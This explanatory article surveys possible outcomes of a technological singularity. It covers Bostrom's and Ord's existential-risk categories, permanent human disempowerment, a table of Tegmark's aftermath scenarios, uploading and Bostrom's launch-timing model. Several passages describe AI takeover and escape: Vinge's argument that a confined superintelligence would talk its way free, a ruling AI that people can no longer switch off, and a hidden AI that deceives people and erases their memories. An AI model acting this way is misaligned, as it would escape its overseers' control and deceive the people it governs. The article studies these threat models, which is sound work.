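# Good and bad outcomes of a technological singularity, including human survival without influence

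## What counts as a good or a bad singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines smarter than humans drive change faster than people can follow or direct. Its possible outcomes range from machines curing disease and ending poverty to machines killing everyone, and discussion tends to focus on these two extremes. In several of the many outcomes between them, people survive, sometimes in comfort, but no longer make any important decisions.

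### Where the idea comes from

In 1951 the British computing pioneer Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should then "expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen, starting with an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". It continues only if each improvement makes at least one more possible, on average, and critics expect diminishing returns instead.

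Good was cautiously hopeful. According to the quotation archive organism.earth, the 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* but did not believe that such a machine would be docile. Vinge replied that it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The essay also spread the word "singularity" in its present sense, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge based the idea on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can try things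 out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds running such trials much faster still would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left other animals. Vinge expected the first of these minds between 2005 and 2030, and thought they might come from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology.

Vinge considered two ways of keeping a superhuman machine safe, confining it and building rules into its mind, and rejected both. He thought confinement would fail because of the difference in speed. If masters who thought a million times more slowly than you confined you to your house, then over some years of your own time you would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than one without them, and competition would favor the unrestrained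 version. For the same reason, Vinge doubted that governments could ban the technology, since a ban would only mean that someone else got it first.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything, which is roughly what Good had in mind. An AI is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gave an early example of misalignment, in which a person asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing that person. This happens because the machine's makers gave it a goal that left out everything else they cared about, not because the machine is malicious.

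An AI takeover happens when misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explained the worry using the example of chimpanzees, which are fairly intelligent but still live at the mercy of humans. Humans gained this power through their mental abilities, and an AI that surpassed those abilities might put humans in the chimpanzees' position. The analogy leaves open whether an AI would use such an advantage. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) grant that resources and continued operation can help a system complete its task, but deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power.

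By December 2026 the question has become practical. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, and in November a committee of five outside experts accepted it (Dan Kagan-Kans, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, November 2026). AI also does some of the research that leads to better AI. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best of 24 recruited experts on eight AI research tasks. But AI does not yet do all of this research by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reported that two models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

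### Three questions in place of two labels

Vinge doubted that anyone could sort the results of a singularity into good and bad. The new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate minds that stay much the same, whereas superhuman minds might copy themselves, merge, and share thoughts directly. Vinge's own examples are also hard to sort. Extinction was one possibility, but perhaps not the scariest. Vinge pointed to the various ways humans treat animals, and to human-like minds that might serve as mere components of larger ones. In the kindest future Vinge described, humans become their own successors, and those who stay unaltered are treated well and perhaps given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

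Vinge's difficulty concerns minds that merge and grow. It applies much less to ordinary people who live through the change unaltered. We can ask whether they survive, whether they live well, and whether they can still change course. The words "positive" and "negative" don't separate these questions. In Vinge's best case, for example, the unaltered people survive and live very well, but they only appear to be in control.

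Philosophers who study the worst outcomes draw similar distinctions. Bostrom's 2002 paper introduced existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition includes disasters that kill nobody. Bostrom divided these risks into "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches" (human life goes on but can never develop into something greater), "shrieks" (a posthuman future arrives, but a very narrow and poor version of what was possible) and "whimpers" (a posthuman civilization slowly and irrevocably loses what people value).

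The revised scheme in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) is built around technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that anyone could feasibly reach. Humanity may go extinct before reaching maturity, or survive but never reach it, which Bostrom calls permanent stagnation. It may also reach maturity in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach it in a good state and ruin things afterwards. One example of the flawed kind is a rich and busy civilization of machines that have no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys the wealth.

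"Humanity" in this scheme means Earth-originating intelligent life, so the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* would not count as extinction if worthy successors carried on. An observer could establish extinction or stagnation from the facts alone, but calling a future flawed requires a value judgment, as Bostrom acknowledges. Two people could agree on every fact about a world governed by a benevolent AI and still disagree about whether an existential catastrophe had occurred.

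Ord's simpler account defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* Ord adds that the focus on humanity does not exclude the value of animals or of successors to our species. His book *The Precipice* (2020) sorts these catastrophes by what becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Ord described to Fitch survivors of a ruined environment who can never be more than foragers, and "a world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

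Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that the simpler concept of extinction would leave out cases that analysts rightly worry about just as much, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilization never returns, or a regime that uses technology to hold the whole world in misery forever. The wider concept also has a practical advantage, since even people who doubt that human extinction would be very bad, for instance because of what humans do to other species, are likely to regard a permanent worldwide tyranny as a catastrophe.

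These definitions do not quite cover comfortable survival without control. Ord's dystopia has to be terrible. Bostrom's flawed future has to waste most of the available value, and whether a well-run world under an AI does so depends on what the AI does with the rest of the universe and on what one counts as valuable. Sienicki and Sienicki cover the case with a separate outcome, permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilization's long-term path and every realistic means of restoring it, "potentially despite continued biological survival and material prosperity". They distinguish this from human extinction, in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, and from irreversible civilizational collapse, in which people may live on but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization.

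These definitions are strict. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived, and a collapse that lasted centuries would not be irreversible if the survivors could still rebuild, even if the result did not resemble the present world. Someone who predicts extinction or irreversible collapse has to explain why recovery fails as well as why the damage occurs.

The endpoints can also overlap, which matters for anyone adding up risks. Sienicki and Sienicki write the total existential event as a union,

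E = E_bio ∪ E_civ ∪ E_agency,

where the terms stand for extinction, permanent loss of civilizational capacity and permanent loss of agency. Take some invented numbers and give each a probability of 10%. If the three never occur together, the chance of avoiding all of them is 70%. If they always occur together, it is 90%. Multiplying the separate chances of escape gives about 73%, but that is correct only if the events are independent, and there is little reason to think they are: a collapse could weaken the institutions through which people keep control of AI, for example.

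A second piece of bookkeeping concerns outcomes that arrive without a disaster. If C is some AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilization, then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

People who picture the danger of a singularity as an explosion, a plague or a war tend to estimate only the probability of a sudden catastrophe. The remaining probability of a bad outcome includes a world in which nothing dramatic happens but people gradually lose their influence. Setting that remainder to zero requires a reason.

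Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future by its biological survival, civilizational capacity and human agency. They don't include welfare, which has to be assessed separately because people can be healthy and prosperous while permanently disempowered, or can make themselves miserable despite having full control of their civilization.

### Influence and formal authority

Influence here means people's real collective ability to change the course of their civilization, as distinct from formal authority. Permanent disempowerment is the loss of that influence with no realistic way to regain it, whether or not people live well. Survival without influence is the outcome in which humans stay alive but are permanently disempowered.

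Formal authority is what the law gives people, such as votes, offices and the right to issue orders. People can keep it after they lose influence, because laws can stay in force when nobody has the means to act on them. For example, a country's parliament might hand its power grid to an AI. At first, human engineers can still run the grid, a rival system could replace the AI, and parliament can change the AI's instructions whenever it likes. Thirty years later, the engineers have retired, the grid is too intricate for anyone to operate by hand, and the hospitals, the water supply and the food trade all depend on it. Parliament still has the legal right to switch the AI off, but doing so would kill a large part of the population. It therefore never uses that right, and can adopt only policies that are compatible with keeping the AI running.

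Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general process as accumulated delegation. People hand over decisions because the automated system is more capable, cheaper or more reliable. Each handover may be sensible, but together they can weaken the institutions through which people object, revise goals and take decisions back.

Delegation is not in itself a bad sign. Patients leave operations to surgeons, and voters leave budgets to ministers. Sienicki and Sienicki require that people keep the practical ability to shape the important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangement, but not that they supervise every action or understand every part of the infrastructure. In its first year, the country in the example keeps all of these abilities, so it has delegated a task without losing influence. Even in its thirtieth year, it has lost control of only one system, which is far less than losing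 control of the course of civilization. Dependence and temporary loss of control also fall short of that, provided there is a realistic way back.

The amount of influence people have is different from the chance that they will lose it for good. Sienicki and Sienicki use H_agency for the amount of influence, from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), and Q_agency for the probability that people keep or regain influence, given some hazardous process. Neither is a calibrated measure. A nation under a brief military occupation has a low H but may have a high Q. If a society still runs its own affairs but is dismantling every means of taking decisions back from its machines, its H is high and its Q is low. Judging only by current influence would make this society seem safer than the occupied nation, even though it may be more likely to lose its influence for good.

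The definition has two remaining difficulties. The first is permanence. Greaves points out that an observer shortly after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover could not know for certain that it would last, however likely that seemed. If "permanent" required certainty, nobody could apply the word in time for it to be useful. The phrase "no realistic way to get it back" is weaker and requires only a judgment about the odds. The second difficulty is the word "together". Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence is distributed. If twelve people directed all the AI, humans would in a sense remain in charge, but everyone else would be disempowered.

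Whether losing influence is in itself bad for people who live well is disputed, and that dispute belongs with the case of a benevolent AI. Bostrom's 2013 paper gives a reason to preserve influence either way. People may be badly confused about what is valuable. If so, preserving "our ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly" has great option value, because a civilization that can steer can correct its mistakes. This gives even someone who cares only about welfare a reason to ask whether people keep their influence. The argument is weaker where an AI would notice and correct the mistakes better than people would.

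### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* contains a well-known list of possible aftermaths. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a line or two. Conn does not score them, so the answers in the table are an interpretation of these summaries, and a reader could reasonably dispute several.

| Scenario | What happens | Do people survive? | Do they live well? | Can they still change course? |
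|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences coexist under property rights | Yes | Probably, if they own something | Unclear; depends on the superintelligences respecting the rights |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads coexist without property and with a guaranteed income | Yes | Yes | Yes |
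| Gatekeeper | An AI interferes only to prevent another superintelligence | Yes | Probably | Partly; technological progress has a permanent ceiling |
| Protector god | A hidden AI raises happiness and preserves the feeling of control | Yes | Yes | No, though they feel that they can |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use what it produces | Yes | Depends on the controllers | The controllers can |
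| Conquerors | An AI gets rid of humans | No | No | No |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs | No | Yes, until the end | No |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who lament their fate | Some do | No | No |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans research toward superintelligence | Yes | Probably not | The rulers can, within limits |
| Reversion | Society returns to pre-technological life | Yes | Unclear | Partly; advanced technology stays out of reach |
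| Self-destruction | Humanity kills itself by other means first | No | No | No |

At least some people survive in nine of the twelve scenarios. People can fairly clearly steer their future only in the egalitarian utopia, and Conn's description of that world mentions no superintelligence. Under the benevolent dictator, the protector god and the zookeeper, people live on but cannot steer. The other five scenarios are mixed, often because some people can steer and others cannot.

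The benevolent dictator and zookeeper scenarios would sit near opposite ends of a scale from utopia to extinction, but in both, an AI holds the power and people can't remove it or choose a different future. Most of the dictator's subjects think the arrangement is good, while the zookeeper's humans feel like caged animals. Work on making a ruling AI kinder could therefore turn the zookeeper's world into the dictator's without giving people back any influence. Someone who also wanted people to have influence would have to work on something else, such as keeping the power to replace the AI.

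In the protector god scenario, the AI hides so well that many people doubt it exists and believe they control their own destiny. Asking them whether they feel free would therefore give the wrong answer. To learn whether they are free, one would have to see what happens when they try to do something the AI opposes.

Some rows also look different under Bostrom's definitions. The gatekeeper's world and the reversion could both count as permanent stagnation, and therefore as existential catastrophes, even if their inhabitants were content and ran most of their own affairs. The descendants scenario is the end of *Homo sapiens* but might not count as extinction under his definition.

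Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a larger collection, gives a similar picture. It sorts 26 futures by how much control humans keep and how well they fare, and finds that most involve surrendering control. This is weak evidence about what will happen, because a list of scenarios reflects what its compilers could imagine and counts likely and unlikely futures equally. It does suggest that good outcomes are harder to describe when people keep control than when they give it up.

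Tegmark's scenarios mostly start from a superintelligence or from something that prevents one. They barely cover survivors in hiding, or ordinary governments and companies that need people less each year. Seven outcomes cover more of the range between utopia and extinction. Humans might become superintelligent themselves, which Vinge thought was the most anyone could ask for. A benevolent AI might rule while people live well. A misaligned AI might keep some humans alive, as in a zoo, or survivors might hold out in bunkers. Machines might do all the work while people live on payments. Institutions might stop needing people and then stop answering to them. Or a few people might control the AI while everyone else loses influence.

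## Humans become superintelligent themselves

In the most hopeful outcome, people keep their influence by becoming superintelligent themselves, so no stronger mind rules them. This might happen through uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer, or through merging, in which a living brain gains so many connections to computers that most of its thinking happens outside the skull.

### Uploading a mind

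The roboticist Hans Moravec described uploading in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, measures a thin layer of brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to switch from the tissue to the program. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the layer and starts on the next one. By the end the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer, which the surgeon connects to a new body. Moravec expected machines to surpass humans in any case, and thought uploading would let people keep up with them.

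In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom divided brain emulation into three tasks: scanning the brain in enough detail, turning the scan into a working model, and running the model. The third task may be the easiest. Moravec estimated that ten trillion calculations a second would match a brain, and supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, though a model that included the chemistry inside each neuron would need far more. Scanning is much further behind. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. Even a complete wiring diagram would show little about how the connections change as a person learns, so the second task would remain.

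If all three tasks succeed, is the upload still the same person? Moravec thought so, because he took a person to be a pattern, not the particular matter that carries it. The body replaces much of its matter over the years, and people don't generally think this kills them. Moravec's surgeon likewise works layer by layer, so that there is no moment when the patient clearly dies.

The usual objection starts with a scanner that leaves the brain intact, so the upload wakes up in the computer while the patient is still lying on the table. From then on they have different experiences, and the patient would hardly agree to die just because the upload will carry on. If the upload is not the patient in this case, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn it into the patient. Moravec's defenders can reply that gradual replacement never produces two people at once. But then your survival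 depends on whether a copy of you exists somewhere else, which is strange. The philosopher Derek Parfit avoided the problem by arguing that identity is not what matters. In his view, people should care whether their memories and character continue, so an upload might be about as good as ordinary survival.

An upload might also not experience anything. Asking it would not help, because an accurate imitation of a brain would report experiences either way. Moravec's button has the same weakness, because as long as the program sends the right signals to the rest of the brain, the patient will say that nothing has changed, even if something has. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 54% of the philosophers who answered thought or leaned toward thinking that uploading is death, and 27% that it is survival. If the larger group is right, uploading everyone would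 amount to Tegmark's descendants scenario, though nobody in that world would be able to tell.

### Merging with machines

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea of merging with machines in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and updated his forecast, with the same dates, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects AI to reach human level by 2029. In his forecast, medicine will then begin to add more than a year to life expectancy each year, so people who stay healthy long enough can keep living. In the 2030s, tiny robots will travel through the bloodstream to the brain and connect its outer layer, the neocortex, to remote computers. By 2045, people will have multiplied their intelligence about a millionfold, which Kurzweil calls the singularity.

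Some of these steps have better support than others. Kurzweil reasons mostly from the long, steady fall in the price of computing, and the 2029 date looks much less eccentric now than it did in 2005. Connections to the brain have no comparable record. Neuralink's first human implant, in January 2024, had 1,024 electrodes and required surgery. Kurzweil's forecast requires a device that reaches neurons throughout the neocortex and that healthy people would accept.

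Even if the connection worked, enhanced humans probably could not keep pace with AI built from scratch. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, and the brain cannot grow along with the machines attached to it. In an invented example, the brain and the machines start out doing equal shares of a person's thinking, and the machines' capacity doubles every year. After ten years, the brain does about a thousandth of the thinking. It may still approve what the machines propose, but its position is then much like that of the parliament that cannot safely switch off the AI running its power grid. If the machines count as part of the person, merging is a slow form of uploading and raises the same doubts about identity. Otherwise, the person has an AI adviser too fast to check and needs it to be aligned, just as everyone else does.

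Uploads, unlike biological humans, could run on faster computers and copy themselves. But they would still inherit the design of a brain that evolved to run on cells, while engineers who build an AI from scratch can leave out whatever slows it down. Vinge doubted that safe machines could compete with unrestrained ones. Staying recognizably human is also a restraint, so it may make uploads less competitive too.

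A bigger problem is probably that AI could become superintelligent before people do. AI already does some AI research more efficiently than human experts, while nobody has uploaded a person. Bostrom treats uploading as one of the things superintelligence might make possible. If superintelligent AI comes first, people can become superintelligent only with the help of an AI that has already overtaken them, or with the permission of whoever controls it. Avoiding this would mean holding AI back until people have improved. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, suggest genetically engineering a team of extremely intelligent people to guide the transition. The ban would have to hold for the roughly two decades those people would need to grow up.

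### What there would be left to do

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom skips past these difficulties and asks how people would live afterwards. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, describes it as a book about what happens "if AI fixes everything". Bostrom assumes both technological maturity and good government, since technology alone does not stop people from oppressing each other.

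Machines in this world do every job better than people can. Bostrom thinks people would lose purpose in much of their leisure as well as their work, because many leisure activities also serve some practical end. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge into their brain. A robot might even look after children better than their parents do. People could also alter their own minds, so they would be bored only if they chose to be.

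Bostrom answers that pleasure needs no further purpose, and that people could have far more of it. They could also appreciate beauty, try to understand difficult things, do things for their own sake, or set themselves artificial goals, as people do when they play golf. Some purposes would survive because they involve other people. If your friend wants you in particular to keep a promise, a machine cannot do it for you. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, suspects that most readers' verdict on these scenarios will be closer to "yuck".

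Humans might also still have one practical task, because machines may be able to find the best way to reach a goal, but somebody still has to decide which goals a civilization pursues when its members disagree. People with no part in that decision would have no influence, even if they lived in a utopia and had many hobbies.

### From the hope to a launch date

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how soon to build superintelligence, given that it might greatly extend human lives. He compares building it to heart surgery that may kill the patient but is the only escape from an otherwise fatal disease, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse aging. The argument relies on these medical advances and does not require uploading.

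Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist regardless of what we choose. It excludes later generations whose existence depends on the choice. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

The simplest version of the model offers two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

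(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 97%. The general rule is

x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0),

where m0 and m1 are yearly mortality before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life also becomes twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years and quality stays the same, it falls to 33%.

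A third option is to wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, so waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it comes. Take a 50% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year. Waiting one year removes about 5 percentage points of risk. It also means that about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes, half of whom a launch would have saved, so the cost is roughly 1.25 points and waiting is worthwhile. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it and costs more. On Bostrom's assumptions the two balance when the risk reaches

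p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k), with k = −ln(1 − s),

where s is the proportion by which the risk falls each year. With no safety progress, k is zero and p* is the same 97% as before. The table shows p* for several rates of progress, along with the waiting times that Bostrom calculates.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
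|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of these waits are short, as Bostrom emphasizes. The second column is at least as important, because it shows that when safety improves by 10% a year, launching at the best time carries almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

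Bostrom then relaxes several assumptions. If people care 3% less about each year than the one before, centuries of extra life count for less, and it is sometimes better to wait longer before launching. For example, if the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years instead of launching at once. But if life after the launch would also be much better, impatience becomes a reason to launch sooner. Bostrom also considers cautious people, who value a tenth extra century less than the first. If the risk starts at 50% or more and falls by 10% a year, they still launch when it reaches about 21%.

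In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. Safety research should go fastest at the start of that pause, because researchers can finally test the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. Risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts about nine months. If people could skip the five-year wait, the best choice would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years, which would bring the launch forward by about four and a half years. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this approach of reaching AGI quickly and then delaying its deployment.

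The slogan depends on that burst of progress, and on someone being able to pause when it comes. The burst would be smaller if a system behaved well only while researchers were testing it. Competition would make pausing harder, and Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. Where tests do work, he would use their results to set the launch date, launching early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

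The best launch date also differs between people. Bostrom thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore tends to favor an earlier launch. Progress against aging without AGI would justify a later one. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most people now alive could still expect to see the launch.

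Bostrom says that none of this supports a particular policy by itself, partly because a badly designed pause could drive the work into military programs or become a permanent ban. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* states its main result less cautiously. The version on Bostrom's website says it is "clear" that building superintelligence reasonably soon raises individual life expectancy, while the version on the forum LessWrong uses the word "plausible".

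### What the model does with a loss of influence

Nothing in the model depends on who is in charge after a successful launch. As an illustration, suppose that everyone survives and gets the medicine but permanently loses their influence, and that this makes each year of life half as good. The threshold becomes

1 − 2 × 40/1,400 ≈ 94%.

Permanent disempowerment lowers the acceptable risk by about three percentage points. If life were only a tenth as good, the acceptable risk would still be 71%.

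This result comes almost entirely from the figure of 1,400 years. Influence may matter little compared with 1,360 extra years of life, and some people would surely give it up for them, especially if they were dying. But if superintelligence adds only 20 years and losing influence halves the quality of life, people get 60 years worth 30 of their present ones, instead of the 40 they already had. They should then refuse to launch even if there is no risk.

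The calculation also treats influence as just one of life's comforts, although much of its value lies in protecting the others. People can live for 1,400 years only if whoever runs the world keeps supplying the medicine, and people without influence cannot insist on it. Suppose they face a 1% chance each year, again an invented number, that their rulers neglect or abandon them and they die. Life expectancy after the launch falls from 1,400 years to about 93, and the threshold falls from 97% to 57%. If life is also half as good, the threshold falls to 14%. So even someone who wants only a long and pleasant life may have strong reason to care about influence, depending on how far they can trust the rulers. The model mostly omits this because it fixes mortality after the launch in advance.

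### Objections and replies

Häggström first objects to Bostrom counting only people alive today. This surprised him because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to future generations. On the forum, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called indifference to everyone else "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions. He added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may deserve some weight in a more complex view. He said philosophers often work out what one position implies before combining it with others.

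Habryka and others also argued about whether ordinary people care about the distant future. Habryka pointed to climate policy and the storage of nuclear waste. His opponents pointed to falling birth rates, and Bostrom to the large debts that governments leave behind. The answer may matter less than it seems, because even a little concern for later generations changes the results a great deal. One commenter on the forum version reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. With a 20% starting risk and 10% progress a year, they would wait about 11 years instead of 8 months. They could still expect about 1,000 years of life, and the risk at launch would drop from about 19% to about 6%. (The same commenter found a misprint in Bostrom's table of delays. A 95% risk that falls by 1% a year calls for a wait of about 31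 years, not 14.)

Other objections concern what the model counts as good for people alive now. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit wrote that they want things that years of healthy life do not capture, such as for the world not to end, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that most people already don't understand the world, and that AI could help them. He left the wish for the world not to end to a future analysis of existential risk. That is a large omission, since a parent who would accept a risky operation might well refuse one that could also kill their children. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but argues that it roughly cancels out, because the young also want their parents and grandparents to live. That may be right about when each relative would prefer the launch, but it leaves out the wish that somebody survive at all.

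Häggström adds that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström wants a solid majority to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, but he does not require unanimity, which would amount to a ban. The surgery comparison leaves out that surgeons explain the risks and let the patient decide, whereas a few developers would decide for eight billion people. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint from Kulveit that one can analyze a choice without saying who should make it. That is fair, but a calculation of what is good for people does not give anyone the right to impose it on them.

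Some commenters thought the model left out the worst outcomes. One of them, cousin_it, pointed out that an AI could serve a few powerful people who keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. Bostrom's model excludes such a life because it gives life after a successful launch a positive value. If a launch would kill nobody but might lead to 1,400 years as bad as present life is good, it would be worth making only if the chance of those bad years were below about 49%. If those years were ten times as bad, the chance would have to be below 9%.

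Others doubted that everyone would get the life-extending treatment. If only 3,000 billionaires got it, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours. Another commenter noted that Bostrom's paper considers what would happen if medicine slowed aging without AGI, but never estimates how likely that is. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, though he said progress had been slow so far.

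The risk falls while people wait, so if the best delay in the model is three years today, it will be about two years a year from now. A commenter on the forum was therefore wrong to argue that the best delay would still be three years next year, and so on forever. Procrastination is still a danger if safety work stalls or if decision-makers keep changing their minds. Bostrom discusses the second problem in a footnote.

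In another footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected share of people who die. A commenter pointed out that the simple model would then also favor killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when average life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from allowing technological progress, and that such a lottery would leave very unequal results. These are good reasons to reject the lottery, but the model doesn't include them, and it may also leave out equally good reasons to reject the launch.

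Häggström suspects that disclaimers like this one let Bostrom publish a case for speed while denying that he recommends it. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and the slogan and forget the assumptions. This has already happened to the 1,400-year figure, which Bostrom told forum readers he had picked somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate a point. In November 2026, the headline of IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) gave the figure without mentioning the risk, though the summary underneath called the estimate theoretical.

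## A benevolent AI rules and people live well

If machines become superintelligent and people do not, the most comfortable outcome is probably that a superintelligence governs the world kindly. People are healthy, rich and safe, but they have no influence, or only what the AI chooses to leave them.

A benevolent AI could come to rule by design. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) imagines developers who use their AI to take over the world, then hand it control once they have worked out how to make it want human society to flourish. People could also hand over control gradually, by delegating one task after another.

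Either way, a lot has to go right. The developers have to give the AI a good understanding of what makes life worth living, whoever controls it has to give up power they could have kept, and one AI has to get far ahead of the others. Tegmark thinks such a lead is more likely if AI goes from below human level to far above it in days rather than decades, because slower progress gives rivals time to catch up. On the other hand, an AI that visibly prevented wars and cured diseases would give people little reason to resist its rule.

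### The dictator and the hidden god

In Tegmark's benevolent dictatorship, everyone knows that an AI rules. It tries to work out what a human utopia would look like and build it. Its makers designed it to do more than maximize reported happiness, which it could do by putting everyone on a morphine drip. The AI has ended poverty and disease, machines do all the work, and people choose among sectors of the Earth that suit different tastes. There are sectors for learning, art, parties, wilderness and computer games, one for farming without the risk of famine, and many for different religions.

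In every sector, nobody may hurt another person, make weapons or try to build a rival superintelligence. Each sector adds rules of its own, and anyone who breaks one can accept the punishment or leave that sector forever. If two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison, they must choose between going to prison and leaving, which means losing their friends there. Every child learns that other sectors exist and that they are free to move. To enforce the rules, the AI has everyone wear a bracelet or implant through which it can watch, punish, sedate or kill them.

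In some ways these people have more control over their lives than most people do now. They can move to a place whose laws suit them and expect to live comfortably there, which few people can do today. But they can't change the arrangement they live under. The AI limits how many children they may have, and those who want humans to have more say keep quiet because they know that challenging it would be suicidal. Tegmark stipulates that most people approve of the AI. In a real case, if people were afraid to object, their stated approval would be poor evidence of what they really thought.

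Tegmark's protector god also tries to make people happy, but it gives more weight to their need to feel in control of their lives. It therefore hides, perhaps after erasing everyone's memory of it, and intervenes only in ways that people will attribute to chance. In the 1930s it might have arranged for Hitler to have a fatal stroke. It might also prevent an accidental nuclear war, or give an inventor a useful idea during the night.

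An AI that hides its existence has to let some preventable suffering happen, because a world without any would reveal it. Tegmark compares this with the British codebreakers of the Second World War, who knew about German submarine attacks in advance but acted on only some of the warnings, so that the Germans would not realize their code had been broken. People also have only the technology that they can understand and invent themselves with hints from the AI, so a child could die of a disease that the AI knows how to cure.

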